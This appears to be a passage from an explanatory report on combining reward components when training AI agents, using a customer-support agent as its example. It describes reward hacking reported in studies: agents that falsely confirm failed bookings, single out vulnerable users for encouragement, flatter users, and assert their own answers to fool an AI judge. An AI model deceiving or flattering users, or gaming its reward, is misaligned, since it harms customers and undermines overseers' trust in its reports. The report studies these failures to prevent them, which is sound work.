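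Yuan and colleagues also found two conditions in which an equal sum did little harm. Under PPO, GRPO's predecessor, accuracy stayed close to its original level, at 54.3. The other test rewarded open-ended answers for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, three qualities that tend to rise together. The equal sum scored 78.9 and the adaptive weights 79.5. However, the same reward model supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so this second test couldn't have detected answers that exploited the model.

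Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a practitioner's account of a sum with five parts. It rewarded a search agent for correct answers and for answers that the retrieved text supported, and penalised it for tool use, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000 of training, the reward had risen to about 0.50, and the text the agent retrieved seemed to support about 88% of its answers. But the share of new questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. (The book's prose dates the split to step 1,302, but its table shows it by step 1,000.)

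Verma first suspected that the agent was running out of room and doubled the maximum length, but the collapse came back. The eventual fix was a gradual gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the other four components).

F1 measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0.5 to about 0.73 over that range. The other components contribute nothing when F1 is 0, about 31% of their value when it is 0.5, and about 73% when it is 1. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking. One drawback is that the gate also multiplies the penalties, so a completely wrong answer is penalized no more after twenty searches than after one. Verma describes training only one small agent, so this is weaker evidence than the two papers' comparisons, but the pattern is much the same.

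### When each repair opens a new exploit

Verma's fix changed how the components combined. Designers often instead add a penalty or exception for the latest exploit, and this can create another. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, describe a sequence of such repairs. They trained a model to design new crystalline materials, with a reward that combined stability, novelty and variety. To score stability, a program estimated each material's energy and compared it with the energies of known materials made from the same elements, since lower energy means greater stability.

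1. At first, the reward kept rising as a material's energy fell below that of its known competitors. The generator moved to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds whose energies the program badly underestimated.
2. The researchers capped the reward, so a material gained nothing by going below its competitors. The generator moved to combinations of elements with few known competitors, where a good score was easy to get.
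3. They stopped scoring any material with fewer than 12 close competitors. Such a material could no longer earn credit, but it couldn't lose any either. The share of unscored materials rose from 19% to 58% during training, almost entirely because the generator rearranged the atoms of single elements, such as magnesium, into new patterns.
4. They gave every single-element material a penalty.

The last repair reduced single elements from 53.5% to 0.4% of the materials that a standard benchmark counted as new and at least nearly stable. The share of all designs that passed the benchmark rose from 13.4% before training to 45.5% after it. The researchers also checked 22 stability claims for the final model against a more rigorous physics calculation, which the reward never used, and 20 agreed with it.

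Repeated repairs can work, at least when researchers have an independent way to check the results. But the gain was narrower than it appears from the headline figure, because the benchmark also counts slightly unstable materials. Out of 2,500 designs, the number that were fully stable, unique and new was 8 before training and 7 after.

The third repair is the most relevant to a support company, which may be tempted to leave out conversations it can't score. For example, if it ignores conversations without a customer rating, an agent that expects a bad rating can avoid the penalty by ending the conversation before the survey appears.

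### The GPT-4o rollback

A new component can also disrupt a reward that seemed to work. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

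OpenAI said the update had "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The feedback was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the new signal weakened the influence of other reward models. OpenAI also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The same article reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users rated it well in a live comparison, and OpenAI released it. That decision therefore relied partly on the same kind of reaction that training had rewarded. T-Tech avoided this by using measures that weren't in the training reward to choose between its agents.

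Agreeing with people probably earns a thumbs-up more easily than correcting them, so this looks like an easy component displacing harder ones. But it is a company's diagnosis after the fact, not an experiment. Users' ratings may have favoured flattery so strongly that any reward that gave them much weight would have gone wrong. In that case, the problem lay as much in the ratings themselves as in how they were combined with other measures.

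### What this could mean for a support agent

The experiments used mathematics, code, search and crystals, so their implications for satisfaction, cost and escalation are inferences. Low cost is probably the easiest of the three to achieve, because an agent can close any conversation quickly. Satisfaction usually rises when the agent solves the problem, so adding it may do less harm, except where flattery raises it. Low cost and correct escalation conflict whenever a customer needs a human.

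These customers could be a particular problem under GRPO. If the agent hands the customer over in none of its eight attempts and closes the conversation quickly in one, even a tiny weight on speed would encourage early closure for the customers whom early closure harms most.

A gate would need a single primary component. The company could use "handled correctly", which is 1 if the agent solves a problem it can solve or hands over one it can't, and 0 otherwise. Satisfaction and cheapness, each from 0 to 1, would then count only for conversations the agent handled correctly:

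reward = handled correctly × (1 + satisfaction + cheapness) / 3.

| Response (illustrative figures) | Handled correctly | Satisfaction | Cheapness | Equal sum ÷ 3 | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Hand over a customer who needs a human | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Flatter the customer and close | 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Close at once | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

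With the equal sum, the agent scores higher by flattering a customer who needs a human than by transferring them to one. The gate removes that incentive and leaves the scores for correctly handled conversations unchanged.

The gate in the earlier comparison of aggregation rules applied to an agent's average scores, so an agent that met both floors kept its credit for low cost even on conversations it got wrong. This gate applies to each conversation separately, so the corner-cutter would get no credit for the 10 conversations it closed that needed a human. But an agent also gets no credit for a needless handover, which at the earlier prices costs the company less than half as much as a missed handover. The company might want to allow some credit for needless handovers.

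The gate also can't protect a primary component that is easy to game. If the company treats a customer's silence as proof that the agent solved the problem, the agent can close a conversation at once and be scored as having handled it correctly whenever the customer says nothing more. Closing at once then earns 0.73, while handing over a customer who needs a human still earns 0.58.

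## What a composite cannot measure, and the checks used beside it

A gate, a product or a weighted sum can only combine what the company records. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent reads her whole purchase history before answering. She gets the right answer at the usual cost, so the satisfaction, cost and escalation measures show nothing wrong. If the history also helps the agent guess what will please her, training will reinforce the habit of reading it.

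Unfair treatment can raise a composite score. Suppose the company owes 100 customers $20 each, and the agent offers everyone $10 and pays the rest only to those who object. If 20 object, the company keeps $800 that it owes to the other 80. Those customers may still leave good ratings, because they don't know what they were owed. A composite that counts refunds as a cost would give the agent a higher score for underpaying them, and complaints wouldn't reveal the problem.

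Some outcomes also arrive too late to include in a composite. A customer may learn that the agent was wrong about her warranty only when the appliance breaks two years later, and by then the company has probably replaced the agent. The company can use an earlier sign, such as whether she writes again within a week, but her silence that week is almost no evidence that the agent was right about the warranty.

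### Satisfaction that comes from false promises

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, and training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The experiments used about 128,000 starting prompts in 28 settings and mostly began with an 8-billion-parameter model that already had safety training.

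In the settings closest to customer support, the agent tried to book something, such as a flight, and its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the agent admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. Across the experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

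Adding cost and escalation to the reward might not have helped. A false confirmation pleases the customer, ends the conversation quickly and avoids an escalation. If the company treats the customer's thanks as proof that the agent handled the case correctly, the lie also passes the gate described in the previous section. To catch it, the company would have to compare the agent's reply with the booking record.

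In another experiment, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as wanting to take drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from what it knew about them and encouraged their harmful desires, while treating nearly everyone else properly. This behaviour would barely change an average over all users.

The researchers simulated these users and wrote the instructions that made the users' ratings exploitable. The experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can lead to, but not how many real customers would give them. Real customers would also eventually discover a missing booking, though perhaps after rating the conversation. The same kinds of harm appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family, so they weren't limited to one model.

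Making a model friendlier can reduce its accuracy even if it isn't trained on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the estimated chance of a wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. A warm support agent might agree that a customer was overcharged before checking the bill. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and users' well-being, describes a similar shift from supporting users to endorsing their beliefs.

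### Judges that make the same mistakes

A composite may have fewer independent parts than it seems to. If one AI model predicts the customer's satisfaction, checks the answer and decides whether the agent should have escalated, a phrase that causes the model to score wrongly could raise all three scores. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent trained on an AI judge's scores inherits the judge's blind spots, and that training the two together can stabilise these blind spots instead of removing them.

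Using several judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If m judges have errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

(one judge's variance) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and even a thousand can't reduce it by more than half.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models. They pretrained five language models on general text, changing only the random seed, then trained each one on a specific task with five different seeds. This produced 25 reward models for each task and model size, which were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

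Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single models, and worked better when their members had different pretraining. They could correct an error that one member made alone, such as a high score for an off-topic reply, but not an error that all five shared. Language models trained against the ensembles still wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for quality, and assistants overused stock formats. Taking the lowest of the five scores was generally worse than using the mean or median. Pretraining several models is expensive, and a support company that buys its judges from AI developers can't easily tell how much the judges' training overlaps.

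Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found a more serious failure when a small model graded its own answers to school mathematics problems. The reward was based on the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when the model was trained with the true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to repeat its answer and assert that it was the only logical conclusion.

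Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four different models, including the one in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found empty arguments that most of the judges accepted. The experiment used small models and only one panel, so a better panel might work for longer. A company still shouldn't take agreement among AI judges as proof that an answer is right.

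### The argument that some distortion is unavoidable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that distortion will remain however a designer trains or evaluates an agent. They make five assumptions:

- The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
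- The agent has limited effort to divide between the dimensions.
- Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and a fixed share of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent uses one tool's output correctly in the next.

In their model, the agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the true objective, which it has absorbed to some degree. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the influence of the evaluation. If a dimension has a true weight of w and the evaluation gives it a weight of r, the agent behaves as if its weight were

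λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, or (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

The agent therefore gives the dimensions outside the evaluation the least weight relative to their true weights. Wang and Huang prove that it never puts more effort into them than would be best, and that it puts in less whenever every dimension gets some effort, which lowers the total value. Because this agent still gives the omitted dimensions some weight, they need not fall to their minimum, unlike in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

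The theorem doesn't determine how much value is lost. Suppose the evaluation covers solving problems but not protecting privacy, the two matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If r = w and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 20% of its effort on privacy instead of 50%, and the company loses about 5% of the best possible value. If λ = 0.9, the agent spends only 1% on privacy and the company loses about 23%.

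The second result applies to agents that gain tools. An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact. The table assumes that half of all pairs interact and that the company adds one check for each new tool.

| Tools (illustrative figures) | Dimensions of quality | Dimensions checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
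| 20 | 115 | 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 100 | 4% |

The share approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang predict that the same model will do worse on unmeasured qualities when it has more tools, and propose experiments to test this.

Their proof requires the evaluation to give the uncovered dimensions no weight. They treat a single overall score as covering one dimension, but one score can respond to many. In the effort model used earlier, a single measure with the right proportions achieves the first best. A score that exactly equalled the true value would satisfy their second assumption and cause no distortion. Almost every real score leaves something out, so their conclusion is still plausible, but it doesn't follow just from the evaluation having fewer dimensions.

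The result about tools has a similar weakness, because the share of dimensions checked can differ from the share of value checked. Most of the 115 dimensions might hardly matter. Wang and Huang also accept that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one. They claim that hacking becomes more severe "without bound", but their proof assumes that distortion always rises as coverage falls, which their main proposition doesn't establish. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start making its own work harder to evaluate.

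### How much detail a safe proxy would need

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a more extreme danger. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy that scores only outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and finds the policy that maximises the proxy. They set a safety threshold no higher than the value of acting with no knowledge at all, and call anything below it catastrophic. Under their assumptions, a proxy that keeps the agent above this threshold must contain at least

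(1/p) × D(v, u)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here v is the safety threshold, and u is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus an allowance for variation. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities v and u. The number p is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. It matters because describing one safe outcome isn't enough if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

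This bound depends heavily on the inputs. With v = 0.5, u = 0.001 and p at one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily available. In Marklund and colleagues' example of an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. The bound would be that large only if safe outcomes were astronomically rarer than in the first calculation, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

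The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good provides no information about any other. This is unrealistic, since a refund on Monday is about as good as one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information needed could still be prohibitive, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

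They also prove that limiting the agent can help. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will do better than acting without knowledge, as long as there is some room for improvement. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The law guarantees that such a combination exists but doesn't include a method for finding it.

Wang and Huang expect neglect from any agent that responds to an incomplete evaluation, and recommend evaluating more dimensions and training the agent to absorb the true objective. Marklund and colleagues expect disaster only from a very capable agent, and recommend limiting its capabilities or continually updating its objective. For a support agent that can only answer questions and look up records, neglect seems much more likely than disaster.

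### Keeping measures out of training

A company can choose some measures before training, keep them out of the reward and the agent's instructions, and score each saved version of the agent on them. If the reward rises while a held-out measure gets worse, the agent has probably started to game the reward. T-Tech used closure and critical errors as held-out measures.

In an earlier test described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of the same preference data, then used one to train a language model and the other only to measure it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think the test probably understated the gaming, because the two reward models shared their pretraining. In their own experiments, reward models also overrated answers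 chosen by another reward model with the same pretraining. A support company would do better to use payment records or customers' later reports than a second AI judge of the same kind.

The held-out measure must also cover situations where the agent might have learned to cheat. Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative models standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and the scores often barely differed from those before training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were the same. Adding general safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm to therapy users.

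A held-out measure becomes a target once the company uses it repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions all mishandle 5% of conversations, and reviewers check 200 conversations from each. By luck alone, the best-looking version will on average appear to mishandle only about 2.4%. A fresh sample would correct for luck, as in the earlier selection example, but it would not reveal mistakes that a version is good at hiding from the reviewers.

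The company can reduce the problem by recording how many versions it compared and keeping a final sample that it uses only once, just before launch. Some selection pressure remains, because the company will try another version if one fails. And if the company keeps its best evidence of solved problems out of training, the agent has to learn from weaker evidence.

### Random review and delayed follow-up

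To find failures that the composite can't detect, the company can have experts review random conversations:

1. Draw the sample from all conversations, including those with good ratings and no complaint.
2. Give reviewers the agent's actions and the company's records as well as the transcript, so that they can see whether a promised booking exists.
3. Hide the agent's score from them, and ask about matters outside the composite, such as privacy and underpaid refunds.
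4. Contact the same customers some weeks later to ask whether the problem stayed solved.

If the agent mistreats 2% of customers, a sample of 150 customers has about a 95% chance of including at least one who was mistreated. The reviews would cost $900, at $6 of staff time each. Comparing the treatment of different groups of customers would take a much larger sample.

Rentschler and Roberts provide some evidence that a few reliable labels can largely prevent accuracy from falling during long training. When they showed the judge the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it fell only slightly. But a mathematics answer is plainly right or wrong, whereas experts may disagree about whether an agent was fair to a customer. These labels also influenced training, so a company that copied the method would need a separate sample to check the results.

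Delayed follow-up is meant to address what Williams and colleagues call myopia, where users rate a reply highly before its harm appears. The job-training programme had the same problem when it counted employment on the day enrolment ended. The main drawback is delay. If a company retrains its agent every week and follows up after 30 days, the results apply to a version four updates old. Some customers also won't reply, so the company should check its own records where it can.

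### Stopping early and staying near a trusted policy

The company can save versions during training and end training when a held-out measure stops improving. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, this would have kept most of the gain and avoided the collapse. They note that stopping early doesn't fix the judge's weakness. It also requires enough true answers to detect when accuracy peaks.

Maier and colleagues recommend stopping earlier still, to leave a safety margin, or using a model too limited to reach the harmful range even with further optimisation. They rely partly on theorems about when large errors make optimisation harmful, which cover only particular distributions. The theorems support leaving some margin but can't determine its size. If harmful behaviour appears within a few rounds, as it did for Williams and colleagues, there may be no safe amount of training on that measure.

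Another way to limit optimisation is to train the agent on

average reward − β × (KL divergence from a trusted policy),

where a larger β keeps the agent closer to the trusted policy. A company might choose a version of its agent that has already passed expert review. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this penalty and ensembles complement each other, because the penalty limits how far the agent moves but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. It also discourages useful changes, and an agent that stays close to a policy with bad habits will probably keep them.

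### Limits that no score can buy off

For some failures, the company can block the action instead of subtracting points, so that the agent's other scores make no difference. T-Tech's reward let a good answer make up for revealing someone else's bonus. A support company could keep private records locked until the customer has proved their identity, cap the refunds its agent can approve, and block any message confirming a booking unless the booking system has issued a reference number.

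In the nearest test, which is less strict than this, Williams and colleagues had an AI judge remove from the training data any conversations it considered harmful. None of the four versions of this filter they tried worked best everywhere. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the agent from lying about successful bookings, but the agent learned to talk customers out of booking instead. A confirmed reference number would be harder to get around than an AI judge, but it wouldn't stop the agent from discouraging bookings either. Hard limits also block some legitimate requests, such as those from customers who have lost access to their email, so these customers need a way to reach a human.

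### Revising the measure

A composite that worked at launch can stop working as the agent, its tools or its customers change. The company can repeat Heckman and colleagues' correlation test each month, using the conversations that experts reviewed at random. If the correlation has weakened, the company should read the failed conversations that scored high to find out what the composite rewarded.

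A correlation can weaken without any gaming. If the agent improves until almost every conversation scores well, the remaining differences will be mostly noise, and the correlation will fall. Gaming can also go unnoticed, because an agent that exploits only 2% of customers will hardly change the correlation. The company therefore has to look at the worst cases as well as the overall correlation.

Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective during use, based on people's reactions to what the agent does, the agent's questions about uncertain cases, and what it observes. They haven't established when this would prevent a catastrophe. Each revision can also open a new exploit, as one did for the crystal generator, so the company should rerun its deliberately bad policies before training on the new version. If it also calculates both the old and new scores for a month, it can tell whether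 the agent has changed or only the scoring has.
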